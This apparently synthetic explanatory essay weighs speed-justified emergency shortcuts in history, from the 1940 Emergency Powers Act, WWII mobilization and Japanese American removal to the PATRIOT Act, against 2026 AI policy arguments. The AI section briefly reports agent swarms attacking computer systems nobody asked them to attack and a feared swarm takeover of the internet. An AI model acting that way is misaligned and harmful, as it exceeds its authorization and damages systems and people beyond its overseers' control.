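# What past emergencies show about bypassing deliberation for speed, and what they predict for AI

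## What is a speed-justified shortcut, and how can history test one?

On 22 May 1940, during the battle for France, the British government asked Parliament for control over all persons and property in the country. According to Hansard (1940), the official record of debates, the House of Commons received the bill that afternoon and passed it without amendment about two hours later, and it passed the House of Lords and became law the same day. The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940 settled very little itself, because it left ministers to write the rules afterwards.

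A speed-justified shortcut is a government measure that skips or shortens a normal step of decision-making on the grounds that there is no time for it. Deliberation here means all the normal steps that let people argue over a public decision and check it, such as legislative debate, public comment, competitive tender and prior review. Governments have often taken such shortcuts when facing wars, terrorist attacks, bank runs and epidemics. Zachary Fine wrote in the New Statesman that speed is the most common justification democracies give for emergency executive power, though he gave examples rather than a count. One example was Franklin Roosevelt's call in 1933 for "undelayed action" against the Depression.

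The definition depends on the reason a government gives, whether or not that reason is a good one. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), an inquiry into hurried British lawmaking, takes the same approach, examining bills which the government "represents to Parliament must be enacted swiftly". The committee avoided the phrase "emergency legislation" because many hurried bills have nothing to do with an emergency, and Parliament deals with many real emergencies at its usual pace. Its examples include responses to terrorism and the banking collapse, but also a bill about the Humber Bridge's debts.

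A state of emergency, a narrower term, is a formal declaration that gives the executive powers it lacks in normal times. The law usually sets a trigger, a condition that must hold before the executive may use those powers. Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI is a "national emergency" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*), but his speech changed nobody's powers because only the president can make such a declaration (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

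### The main kinds

Shortcuts differ in which step they remove. Six kinds cover most of the historical cases.

- Compressed legislative debate. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* describes how ministers recalled the British Parliament on a Saturday in April 2025, the first Saturday recall since the Falklands war, to fast-track a law on the steel industry.
- Broad delegation, in which a legislature grants wide decision-making power to the executive. Clement Attlee, who presented the 1940 bill, told the Commons that "the whole meat of it" would come in later orders, as Hansard records.
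- A waived tender or comment period. In 2020 British officials bought protective equipment from suppliers they had picked without competition.
- Relaxed prior approval. US regulators let COVID-19 vaccines into use in December 2020 under an emergency authorization, before full licensing.
- Secrecy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency intercept some communications without warrants, and the public learned of it only in 2005.
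- Limits on court review. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, French officials could order police raids and house arrests without going to a judge first, under a state of emergency that the New Statesman essay puts at almost two years.

One measure can belong to several kinds at once. The 1940 Act, for example, combined compressed debate with very broad delegation. Each kind also comes in degrees. The Lords committee said that a fast-tracked bill goes through all the normal stages with less time between them, and it described a "spectrum" from slightly hurried bills to those that complete every stage in one day.

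### The urgency argument about AI

In 2026 the argument from urgency came up repeatedly in debates about AI, and from opposite directions.

One side holds that law is too slow to prevent a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in a data center. By September, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

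Amodei invokes this urgency mostly to argue for more time. He proposes slowing the technology so that safety work can catch up and the public can deliberate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but rejects a general pause. Somebody has to impose the slowdown, though, and if a legislature rushes it through, there will be little deliberation about the law itself.

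Others on this side are more impatient. Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that "the window to control AI is closing," but she proposes a faster kind of ordinary lawmaking. Congress would first debate the rules, then write firm duties and deadlines into statute, along with default rules that take effect automatically whenever the responsible agency misses a deadline.

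The other side holds that law and procedure are too slow to win a technological race. In a strategy memo dated 9 January, the US Department of War (2026) told its commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) The memo orders the department to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release and tells staff to judge trade-offs "as if we were at war". It also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports a civilian version of this argument from David Sacks, who estimated the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could end it.

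The Barrier Removal Board is a shortcut in the full sense because it skips steps in a procedure, whereas Sacks only argues against making new rules, which skips none. The same person can also favor more procedure in one area and less in another. In a single essay, Amodei calls for binding tests for AI models and faster approval for the drugs that AI may help discover. He also concedes the main drawback of legislating early. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew the exact form the risks would take, so a law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

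### Four tests, and why each is hard to apply

Four questions apply to any shortcut, whether in war, counter-terrorism, banking, public health or AI. Did it deliver what its makers promised? Was speed needed? Did it end? Did anyone misuse it? The answers are hard to settle even for the 1940 Act, which is famous and well documented.

Delivery is hard to judge because nobody can observe the Britain in which Parliament spent a fortnight on the bill, or never passed it. The country's survival is not by itself evidence for the Act. UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940*, a short history of the measure, notes that some historians think it gave the government too little power to be of much use and served mainly as a gesture to intimidate the enemy. James Maxton, a left-wing critic, believed at the time that the government could already have done everything Attlee described under a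 similar Act of 1939. In the Lords, Viscount Caldecote conceded that powers to control essential industries existed and that the government had not used them widely. But Hansard records that Lord Strabolgi, a Labour peer, named real gaps. Officials could not demolish a building that blocked the fire of anti-aircraft guns, and they could not strengthen a cellar as an air-raid shelter without the landlord's consent. The Act therefore filled some gaps, but this does not show how much of the later war effort it caused.

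Larger samples help less than one would hope. The Law Society told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that rushed legislation is "invariably bad", but its own witness could name only one fast-tracked law that had proved redundant or unworkable, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. The law professor John McEldowney conceded that the effect of scrutiny on a law's quality is difficult to prove. Still, this is weak support for haste, because a law can work exactly as its drafters intended and do harm for years.

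Whether speed was needed depends on how far back one looks. Strabolgi supported the 1940 bill and called it "overdue", and Maxton wished that Parliament had acted "in rather calmer days". If they were right, Parliament had to rush on 22 May but could have avoided this by acting over the preceding winter. Anyone judging the shortcut therefore has to specify which period they mean. Even on 22 May, part of the bill was not urgent. It extended the 1939 Act by a year, although that Act did not expire until August. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the Lords committee that officials find it nearly irresistible to attach "one or two things from the back pocket" to a fast-moving bill.

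The alternative to passing a bill in one day is also rarely the full normal timetable, and may be a week. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, thought that many fast-tracked bills had moved faster than their circumstances required. One clue to whether the speed was needed is what the government does with the time it saves. Attlee, for example, told the Commons that a munitions board would meet that same night. Another clue is whether the bill keeps moving quickly. The committee found six bills that had passed through the Commons in a day and then gone through the Lords at normal speed. This pattern looks like false urgency, though it also had innocent explanations, including that governments control the timetable more firmly in the Commons.

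A law's expiry date doesn't reliably show whether an emergency power ended. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and the 1940 Act needed renewal every year. But a legislature can renew a temporary power by habit or move it into permanent law. Robert Higgs's ratchet effect, the claim that government powers grow in a crisis and afterwards shrink only part of the way back, concerns the powers that remain. Persistence doesn't prove failure, though, because some dangers last. When the New Statesman essay appeared, 31 of the 58 national emergencies declared in the United States since a 1976 law were still in effect. Those 31 included both stale declarations and sanctions that presidents still had reasons to keep.

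Misuse is the hardest to identify. The 1940 Act allowed any regulations that appeared "necessary or expedient" for the war and for public order, wording so broad that almost no use falls outside it. One clear form is repurposing, which means using an emergency power for a purpose other than the one the legislature granted it for. The law professor Brice Dickson told the Lords committee that no legal mechanism in Britain prevented this. Carelessness is perhaps more common. One member complained in the 1940 debate that an authority had requisitioned 160 public vehicles four days earlier and that 100 were already under repair.

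The usual remedy is review by an audit, inquiry or court once the measure is in force. Members of the Commons relied on a version of it in 1940, when H. B. Lees-Smith argued that the House could safely hand over such powers because it could question ministers on any sitting day. But review makes cases harder to compare, because misuse comes to light where somebody looks for it. A country with good auditors and a free press will therefore seem to have more misuse than a country with neither.

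### The limits of a few cases

Another problem is that triumphs and scandals become famous, while ordinary shortcuts such as the Humber Bridge bill do not. The cases everyone cites are therefore a poor guide to the rest. David Miers estimated in evidence to the Lords committee that fast-tracked bills were under five percent of British legislation over twenty years, and he found it remarkable how little academic work existed on them.

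Survivorship bias further distorts the record. Fine's essay states that "democracies have only survived by consistently resorting to anti-democratic measures". That may be true, but surviving democracies alone can't confirm it. Germany's Weimar Republic also relied heavily on emergency decrees, and it collapsed.

Another problem is the lack of a comparison group. Ideally, we would compare what happened after governments got shortcuts with what happened after legislatures refused similar ones. But Eric Metcalfe of the legal campaign group JUSTICE told the committee that he knew of no occasion in 20 or 30 years on which Parliament had turned down a request to fast-track a bill. Without refusals, we can't make that comparison, and scholars still dispute whether executive dominance in a crisis can be avoided at all. A handful of cases can show that something is possible and how it happened, but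 not how often it happens.

### When a shortcut pays

The following inequality is this reference's own device, not a finding from the literature. A shortcut pays when

*D* > *E* + *P*

An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its probability. *D* is the expected loss from delay, which is the probability that harm strikes while the normal procedure runs, multiplied by the damage the measure would have prevented. *E* is the added expected loss from errors that deliberation would have caught. *P* is the expected loss from the power being misused or lasting longer than needed. If a measure does not work, *D* is zero, even in a real emergency.

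Whether a shortcut is justified depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with, as an invented example shows. Suppose the ordinary route takes a year and the shortcut takes one month. Each month there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of damage, and the measure would prevent half of that damage. Eleven months of delay then carry an expected loss of roughly 5 units. If mistakes made in haste add 2 units of loss and the power itself adds another 2, the shortcut is worth taking. But suppose Parliament could have done the job in three months. The shortcut then saves only two months, worth about 1 unit, and is worth taking only if the extra scrutiny would have removed less than 1 of those 4 units of loss.

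The two sides of the AI debate count very different harms as *D* and *E*. In the Department of War memo, *D* is the harm from falling behind an adversary and *E* is the harm from imperfectly aligned models. For Amodei, *D* is the harm those models might do and *E* is the harm from badly aimed rules. The memo asserts which side of the inequality is larger without estimating any of its terms.

Very large losses make this kind of reasoning unreliable. If the disaster in *D* is big enough, even a tiny probability of it will outweigh everything on the other side, and any shortcut will seem justified. Sanders's line that he "would rather be safe than sorry" has this form, and so does an instruction to weigh risks as if in wartime. The same logic would justify a hurried ban and a hurried rollout equally well. *P* has no obvious upper limit either, since AI could help a government entrench its own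 power, a danger Amodei himself raises. The size of the feared disaster is therefore weak grounds for a shortcut without separate evidence on how likely the disaster is to strike during the delay and whether the measure would stop it.

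## Which wartime mobilization powers worked, and which did harm?

During the Second World War, Congress let US officials buy, build and ration materials without most of the usual procedures, and President Franklin Roosevelt let the army remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast without hearings. The government defended both by saying there was no time. That was largely true of buying, building and rationing, but the general in charge of the removal had written that time was not the problem. The War Department rewrote his report and tried to destroy every copy of the original.

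### The War Powers Acts

Roosevelt signed the *First War Powers Act* on 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its first title let him move functions from one executive agency to another by published order, without asking Congress to pass a law each time. Its second title let him exempt any agency working on the war from the laws on making and amending government contracts whenever he thought this would help the war effort.

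In the order implementing the second title, Roosevelt wrote that advertising and competitive bidding "need not be required". An officer who wanted ten thousand generators no longer had to publish a specification, wait for sealed bids and accept the lowest. He could go straight to a firm he thought capable, agree on a provisional price, pay part of it in advance and change the terms later.

This delegation was broad, but Congress withheld more than the British Parliament had in May 1940. It banned contracts whose fee was a percentage of cost, because a supplier on those terms earns more by spending more. It also left existing profit limits in place and kept the General Accounting Office, the government's auditor, outside the president's control. The first two titles were to expire six months after the war, when each agency would get its old functions back. The third title, on foreign exchange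 and foreign-owned property, had no end date, and presidents kept using its powers in peacetime until Congress cut them back in 1977.

Deciding who got scarce steel and copper required another law, the *Second War Powers Act, 1942*. Congress took longer to pass this one, and Roosevelt signed it on 27 March, nearly sixteen weeks after Pearl Harbor. It let him put military orders ahead of all others and force firms to accept them. When he expected a shortage of a material, he could allocate it on whatever conditions he thought necessary. Nobody could sue a firm for breaking a civilian contract in order to comply, and anyone who willfully disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

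Roosevelt was directing industry before this act passed. He had set up the War Production Board in January under a narrower priorities power that Congress had granted in 1940 and widened in 1941. The War Production Board's *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942) lists the orders issued up to 30 January. "M" orders governed the distribution of materials, "P" orders gave firms a preference rating that moved them up the queue, and "L" orders limited or stopped civilian production. Carmakers stopped building civilian cars that February. The sixteen weeks that Congress spent on the second act therefore seem to have delayed little.

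The system worked badly at first. The army and navy gave top ratings to more orders than there was metal to fill, so a top rating soon meant very little. In 1942 the board's statisticians, among them the economist Simon Kuznets, calculated that the economy could not meet the military's production targets. The army's supply chief wanted to suppress the analysis, but after an angry argument the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut their program for 1943 by roughly $13 billion. In 1943 the board moved to the Controlled Materials Plan, under which it allotted quantities of each quarter's steel, copper and aluminum to the main agencies, which divided their shares among their contractors. The board took about a year to turn its power to allocate materials into a workable method, and the internal argument helped it do so even though it slowed things down.

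### Output and its cost

American factories and shipyards built about 300,000 aircraft, more than 80,000 tanks and some 2,700 Liberty ships, most of them after the War Powers Acts. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, the economic historian Field (2025) estimates that by December 1941 barely 5 percent of the period's real defense spending had taken place and manufacturers had finished only one in twelve of the aircraft. Economic mobilization peaked in November 1943. Field finds it hard to see how mobilization could have gone faster, and points out that the Normandy landings of June 1944 depended on it.

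In the "production miracle" account, World War II taught American industry to be efficient. Ilzetzki writes in *Learning By Necessity* (2023) that economists have long used the war as evidence that producers get better with scale and experience, but that most of this evidence is only a correlation between a plant's sales and its productivity.

Field argues that manufacturing as a whole became less productive. His measure is total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given quantity of labor and capital, and he calculates its growth as

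*TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labor growth − 0.3 × capital growth*

Manufacturing capital, including plants that the government paid for, grew by 6.75 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. That alone should have added about 2 percentage points a year to output growth, but output grew too slowly to match the extra inputs. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year over this period, after rising by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. By 1948, the same inputs produced roughly 9 percent less output than in 1941. For the war years alone, 1941 to 1945, Field puts the drop at 5.1 percent a year.

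The wartime figures are less reliable because there was no civilian market for bombers to establish their value. Field's example is the switch from the B-24 to the B-29, a bomber that cost about three times as much. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, productivity stayed the same, but if it was worth only two, productivity fell by a third. Government statisticians at the time assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field avoids most of the problem by comparing 1941 with 1948, since factories in both years mainly made goods for civilians.

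Ilzetzki (2024) provides the best evidence on the other side. The study uses newly digitized aircraft production records and shifts in demand between planes with different strategic roles to separate the effect of government orders from correlation. More orders raised productivity on a production line, mostly in plants short of capacity. Managers improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism.

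These findings are compatible because workers on a B-24 line can get faster every month, while the industry's productivity can still fall when it scraps the line and starts again on a different plane. Field blames mainly these sudden changes in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and stop-start production. Some of that would have happened under any rules, but the controls themselves probably caused some of it, since a firm that doubts it will get steel next month has a good reason to hoard it.

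Officials promised weapons in 1942 and delivered them. The claim that mobilization also laid the foundations of postwar prosperity came later, and Field's figures are strong evidence against it. It is harder to tell how much of the output came from waiving the rules and how much from government spending and the national mood. No major power in the war armed itself through sealed bids, so the American method has no comparison case.

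The rubber shortage shows the limits of acting fast, because no emergency power in 1942 could make up for the U.S. government's earlier failure to prepare. Japan had cut off almost all of the country's natural rubber by April of that year, and *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* argues that the shortage damaged both productivity and military capability. The risk had been widely foreseen, and the government could have stockpiled rubber, planted guayule (a desert shrub that yields it) or built synthetic rubber factories in time.

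### Checking the contracts afterwards

Without bids, officials often had to set prices for goods nobody had made before, and they often set them too high. Two kinds of later review caught some of the overpricing.

The Truman Committee, a special Senate committee led by Harry Truman, then a little-known senator from Missouri, began work in March 1941. It started before the War Powers Acts because the government was already building army camps on loose terms. Its members visited sites, called witnesses and published their findings while the work was still under way. In 1943 it exposed a Curtiss-Wright plant in Ohio that was passing defective aircraft engines and a mill that was faking tests of its steel plate. The usual estimate is that the committee saved $10 billion to $15 billion, though this is a guess about what officials would otherwise have spent. The committee itself cost well under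 a million dollars over the war. It did not examine the atomic bomb project, because Truman agreed in 1943 to the secretary of war's request to leave certain secret plants alone.

Renegotiation dealt with price more directly. Under a law of April 1942, officials reviewed what a contractor had earned from war work over a year and took back whatever they judged excessive. They recovered about $10 billion, but the government's net gain was well under half of that, because wartime taxes would have taken most of those profits anyway. Contractors complained, fairly, that "excessive" had no clear meaning, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1948.

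Neither check did much to change who got the work. The hundred largest contractors took about two-thirds of the value of the main war contracts, partly because officers in a hurry went to firms they had heard of. Bad prices were easier to correct, because the government could buy quickly, work out later what it should have paid and recover some of the difference. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, renegotiation reduced *E*, the loss from hasty mistakes, without adding to the delay.

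### Research without the usual procedures

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) is probably the best American example of a shortcut that worked. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, took a one-page proposal to Roosevelt on 12 June 1940. By the end of the month Bush was chairing a new committee to fund military research, paid for in its first year from the president's discretionary budget. In June 1941 Roosevelt expanded it into the OSRD, which also covered medical research and received funds from Congress.

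The agency ran almost no laboratories of its own. It surveyed the country's universities and companies to learn who could do what, then offered contracts to the institutions that needed the fewest new staff and buildings. It put speed and quality ahead of cost and did not try to spread the money around, so ten states received 90 percent of it. A project could get through review within a week. Bush's staff then sent a letter of intent, and researchers usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Most contracts ran for about six months, with an understanding that good work would bring an extension. Each contract specified a problem and a date for the final report, and the scientists chose the method.

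A dispute over patents almost stopped the research program. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. Bush's committee gave way and let most industrial contractors keep their patents if they gave the government a free license for military use. It kept the stricter terms for medicine, the big university laboratories and, later, atomic research.

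OSRD skipped competitive bidding but kept expert review. Committees of specialists voted on weapons proposals every week, and in medicine more than thirty committees graded each application. Peer review on that scale was new to medical research. OSRD shortened review but kept the people best able to do it, which is a much milder shortcut than dropping review altogether.

By mid-1946, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. The results included large advances in radar, the proximity fuze (which sets off a shell near its target) and the mass production of penicillin, as well as early work on the atomic bomb. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on all OSRD-funded inventions and finds that the contracts helped create technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech businesses and jobs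 until at least the 1970s. The agency picked places that were already strong, so some of that growth might have happened without it, but a pattern that lasts a generation is hard to attribute to wartime spending alone.

Gross and Sampat take the model's limits seriously. Much of the evidence on how well the agency ran comes from the people who ran it. The agency drew on existing basic science and on gifts from Britain, including the device central to modern radar. It also had a nearly unlimited budget and users who badly wanted its products.

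### Executive Order 9066

On 19 February 1942 Roosevelt signed an order that named no group but let the secretary of war and his commanders exclude anyone from areas they chose. The next day the secretary passed the power to Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the western states. A month later, after little debate, Congress made it a crime to disobey him. Senator Robert Taft called the law the "sloppiest" criminal law he had ever read, but did not oppose it. DeWitt imposed a curfew in late March and then cleared the coast district by district. The federal appeals ruling in *Hirabayashi v. US* (Ninth Circuit, 1987) gives the timetable for one Seattle student. The exclusion order appeared on 10 May, he had to report within two days, and the army wanted everyone out by the 16th.

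The government held about 120,000 people in camps, about two-thirds of them American citizens. Many lost farms, homes and businesses that they had only days to sell.

The government argued in court that an unknown number of these people were disloyal and that it had to deal with the whole group "at once". Solicitor General Charles Fahy told the Supreme Court that the urgency ruled out individual hearings. The Court unanimously upheld the curfew in June 1943. In *Korematsu v. United States*, in December 1944, it upheld the exclusion by six votes to three. The majority said it could not reject the military's finding that it was impossible to separate the loyal from the disloyal immediately. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that the Court had nothing to rely on except DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement".

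The dates make the claim look doubtful. Roosevelt signed the order 74 days after Pearl Harbor, and the Seattle deadline fell 160 days after it. Justice Frank Murphy, another dissenter, noted that Britain had brought about 74,000 German and Austrian residents before 112 tribunals within six months and interned only about 2,000 of them. American officials also held individual hearings for Germans and Italians. In Hawaii, much closer to the fighting, people of Japanese ancestry made up over a third of the population, and the authorities interned between 1 and 2 percent of them.

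Better evidence came to light in 1982, when the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the only surviving copy of DeWitt's original report in the National Archives. DeWitt had written that nobody could reliably tell the loyal from the disloyal, and added, "It was not that there was insufficient time". War Department officials, who had a case before the Supreme Court, were alarmed and suggested about 55 changes. DeWitt eventually gave in. The officials replaced the sentence about time with one saying that the loyalties of these people "were unknown, and time was of the essence". They also cut a phrase saying the removal would last for the whole war. An officer then certified that he had watched the drafts burn. Murphy quoted the inserted words in his dissent without knowing where they came from.

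DeWitt had given his real reason in his recommendation to the secretary of war. Iyeki (2017) quotes him there calling the Japanese "an enemy race" whose "racial strains are undiluted" even in citizens born in America. In the same document, he took the absence of sabotage so far as a sign that sabotage was coming, reasoning that no evidence could have overturned. By the 1987 appeal, the government's own lawyers agreed that he had acted on racist views and had made no military judgment about time.

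Other officials knew that his facts were wrong. In *Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction* (1984), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Navy, the Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission all had information that contradicted him, particularly his claims about illegal radios and signals to enemy ships. DocsTeach, a National Archives teaching site, also cites FBI reports that contradicted him. Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote to warn the Supreme Court about the conflict. Their superiors weakened it twice, and the printed version no longer mentioned any contradiction.

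Even if time had been short in the spring of 1942, that would have justified only moving people first and holding hearings in the summer. The government held no hearings that summer or for most of the following year. Yet when the army wanted Japanese American recruits in early 1943, officials gave every adult in the camps a loyalty questionnaire within weeks. The process was clumsy, and most families remained in the camps. The army did not lift the exclusion until January 1945, and the last camp closed in March 1946.

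There is also no sign that the removal prevented anything. A commission that Congress set up in 1980 heard more than 720 witnesses and concluded unanimously that military necessity had not justified it. It blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". The federal courts threw out the convictions of Fred Korematsu in 1984 and Gordon Hirabayashi, the Seattle student, in 1987. In 1988 Congress apologized and granted $20,000 to each survivor, about 82,000 people in all, but many others had already died. These measures could not restore three years spent in a camp, whereas renegotiation could recover an overpayment within a year or two.

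A longer debate in Congress might well have ended in the same law. A House committee held hearings along the coast in February and March 1942, and most of its witnesses wanted the Japanese Americans removed, including farmers' groups that stood to gain from it. The important steps the government skipped were giving each person a hearing and giving the courts an honest account of the facts.

Britain's record is mixed. Tribunals had already reviewed most enemy nationals in the country when France began to fall, but in the panic of mid-1940 the government arrested some 27,000 anyway, many of them Jewish refugees. It also held about a thousand people at a time under Regulation 18B, which let the home secretary detain British subjects without trial, and in 1941 Britain's highest court declined to examine his reasons. But members of Parliament attacked the mass arrests in July 1940, and the government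 soon began releases. Most of the refugees were free by the end of 1941. Parliament's power to question ministers, which Lees-Smith had offered as the safeguard in May 1940, helped in this case.

### What ended and what stayed

Most American controls over production ended quickly. Others lasted for years after the fighting, or never went away.

| Measure | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| War Production Board | January 1942 | Autumn 1945 |
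| Federal price control | January 1942 | Mostly by November 1946 |
| OSRD | June 1941 | December 1947 |
| Access to individual census records | March 1942 | 1947 |
| British identity cards | September 1939 | February 1952 |
| US income tax withholding | July 1943 | Still in force |

The expiry dates in the statutes did not reliably show when the powers would end. Most of the Second War Powers Act was due to expire on 31 December 1944, but Congress extended it several times. One title let the Commerce Department give individual census records to any agency that wanted them for the war. In 1943 the Census Bureau used it to give the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry around Washington. Congress repealed that title in 1947. The power to allocate materials also lapsed, but Congress restored it for the Korean War in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

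Price control ended because voters and businesses were tired of it. Congress let it lapse in the summer of 1946 and then restored a weaker version, and prices rose by about 18 percent over the year. This suggests that the controls had been holding prices down, and that they could not have done so for much longer.

Identity cards are the clearest case of repurposing. Parliament introduced them in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing, and by 1950 government bodies were using the register for 39 purposes. That December a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding, and Willcock refused to show his card. He lost his appeal in 1951, but the judges criticized the police for routinely using a wartime power to demand cards, and the government scrapped the cards the next year.

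Withholding, under which employers deduct income tax from wages, is a wartime measure that outlasted the war, as Higgs's ratchet effect describes. But it is a weak example of a shortcut that remained after its justification ended. Congress debated it for months in 1943, and later Congresses kept it because it collects tax efficiently.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, in the middle of the Korean War, Truman, by then president, faced a strike that would have closed most of the country's steel mills. Hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary to seize the mills. The secretary of defense swore that any stoppage would endanger soldiers at the front. Truman could instead have used a 1947 law that let a court delay strikes for 80 days, but he disliked the law, and the union had already postponed the strike for longer than that.

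A district judge ruled against President Truman within three weeks. On 2 June 1952, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president could not take the steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress had considered granting such a power in 1947 and decided against it. Justice Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, wrote that the framers suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

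The case is valuable because refusals are so rare. The strike went ahead and lasted 53 days. It did serious economic damage and slowed some shell production, but the shortage the government had predicted at the front did not occur. The army had stocks to draw on, though, and one refusal can't show that such warnings are usually exaggerated.

The steel seizure case shows that a court can act within weeks under the right conditions. The steel companies could afford good lawyers, the mills were far from any battlefield, and the main facts were public. Above all, the judges could rule on what Congress had authorized without deciding whether the emergency was real. Korematsu had none of these advantages. His appeal depended on a military judgment that the Court felt unable to question, and the evidence against that judgment was in the government's own files.

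## What did fast security legislation after 9/11 achieve?

Truman had to give up the steel mills because he had seized them without Congress's approval. George W. Bush went to Congress the day after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Within 45 days of the attacks, he had signed a broad authorization for war and a long surveillance law, the USA PATRIOT Act.

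The results were uneven. Decent evidence supports some modest changes, such as stronger cockpit doors and easier information sharing between agencies. The most intrusive program to come out of the PATRIOT Act was a database of Americans' phone records, and an official board that reviewed the secret files found no attack it had stopped.

### Forty-five days

| Date in 2001 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
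| 14 September | Congress passes the force authorization | Senate 98–0, House 420–1 |
| 3 October | House Judiciary Committee approves a surveillance bill | 36–0 |
| 11 October | Senate passes its own version | 96–1 |
| 12 October | House passes a substitute for the committee's bill | 337–79 |
| 24 October | House passes the final PATRIOT Act | 357–66 |
| 25 October | Senate passes the final PATRIOT Act | 98–1 |

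Bush signed the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) on 18 September. *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (Grimmett, 2006) describes how party leaders negotiated the text directly with the White House and skipped the committee stage. The Senate voted on a Friday morning and agreed to hold no more votes until after the following Wednesday, so any change by the House would have delayed the measure for days. The House passed it that night, after rejecting a motion that would have required the president to report every 60 days.

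The bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October, 23 days after the vote. Congress could probably have taken another week without delaying the war, though the quick, nearly unanimous vote also showed resolve.

The PATRIOT Act took longer, and members complained more. On the morning of 12 October, House leaders replaced the bill that the Judiciary Committee had approved unanimously. *House Report 107-238* (2001) shows that the House Rules Committee voted six to three against letting the House take up the Judiciary Committee's version. Members had an hour to debate the bill and could not offer amendments. The debate appears in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2975, PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001). William Delahunt, a Judiciary Committee member, said that "nobody had the time to even peruse" the new text, which he put at 187 pages. David Obey asked the House to wait until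 Monday.

It did not wait, but the two chambers then needed another twelve days to agree on a final version, so taking a weekend to read the bill would probably not have delayed the law.

That final version reached the House floor on 23 October, the same day it was introduced. The House had closed its offices because of anthrax in the mail, and the ACLU (2001), a civil liberties group, wrote that staff could not get to their papers. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act* (2009), John Conyers, the Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, complained that his side had only two copies of the bill. The committee's chairman, James Sensenbrenner, replied that members had already argued over everything in it. He also said, according to the U.S. Congress record of the debate, that a formal conference between the chambers "would merely delay passing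 powers that law enforcement vitally needs". His argument had some merit, since much of the text had been in circulation for two weeks.

Congress moved more slowly on airport security, the weakness that the hijackers had exploited. The Senate voted 100 to 0 on 11 October to overhaul it, but House leaders did not want to make screeners federal employees, and Bush did not sign a law until 19 November. How quickly Congress acted seems to have depended on political agreement as much as on danger.

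### Section 215 and the phone records

From 1998, the FBI could ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that approves national security surveillance, to order transport companies, hotels, storage firms and car rental firms to hand over records. The FBI had to give facts suggesting that the person the records were about was a foreign agent. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act extended this power to "any tangible things" held by anyone, and let the FBI use it whenever it wanted the items for an authorized terrorism or spying investigation.

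Attorney General John Ashcroft announced in September 2003 that the FBI had never used the power, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI obtained its first order in May 2004. Congress could therefore have debated this part of the Act for longer, whatever the case for passing other parts quickly.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting phone records in bulk since October 2001 on the president's authority alone. In March 2006 Congress renewed Section 215 and, as a safeguard, required the FBI to show that the records it wanted were "relevant" to an investigation. Two months later, government lawyers used the same word to bring the phone program under the law. They argued that every call record in the country was relevant because the FBI was investigating al-Qaeda, unknown al-Qaeda operatives had probably made some calls in the United States, and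 nobody could find those calls without searching all of them.

The secret court accepted the argument and ordered phone companies to hand over the numbers, time and length of their customers' calls every day, but not the content. It renewed the orders roughly every 90 days. The court's first opinion explaining why the statute allowed this came in August 2013, two months after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the program.

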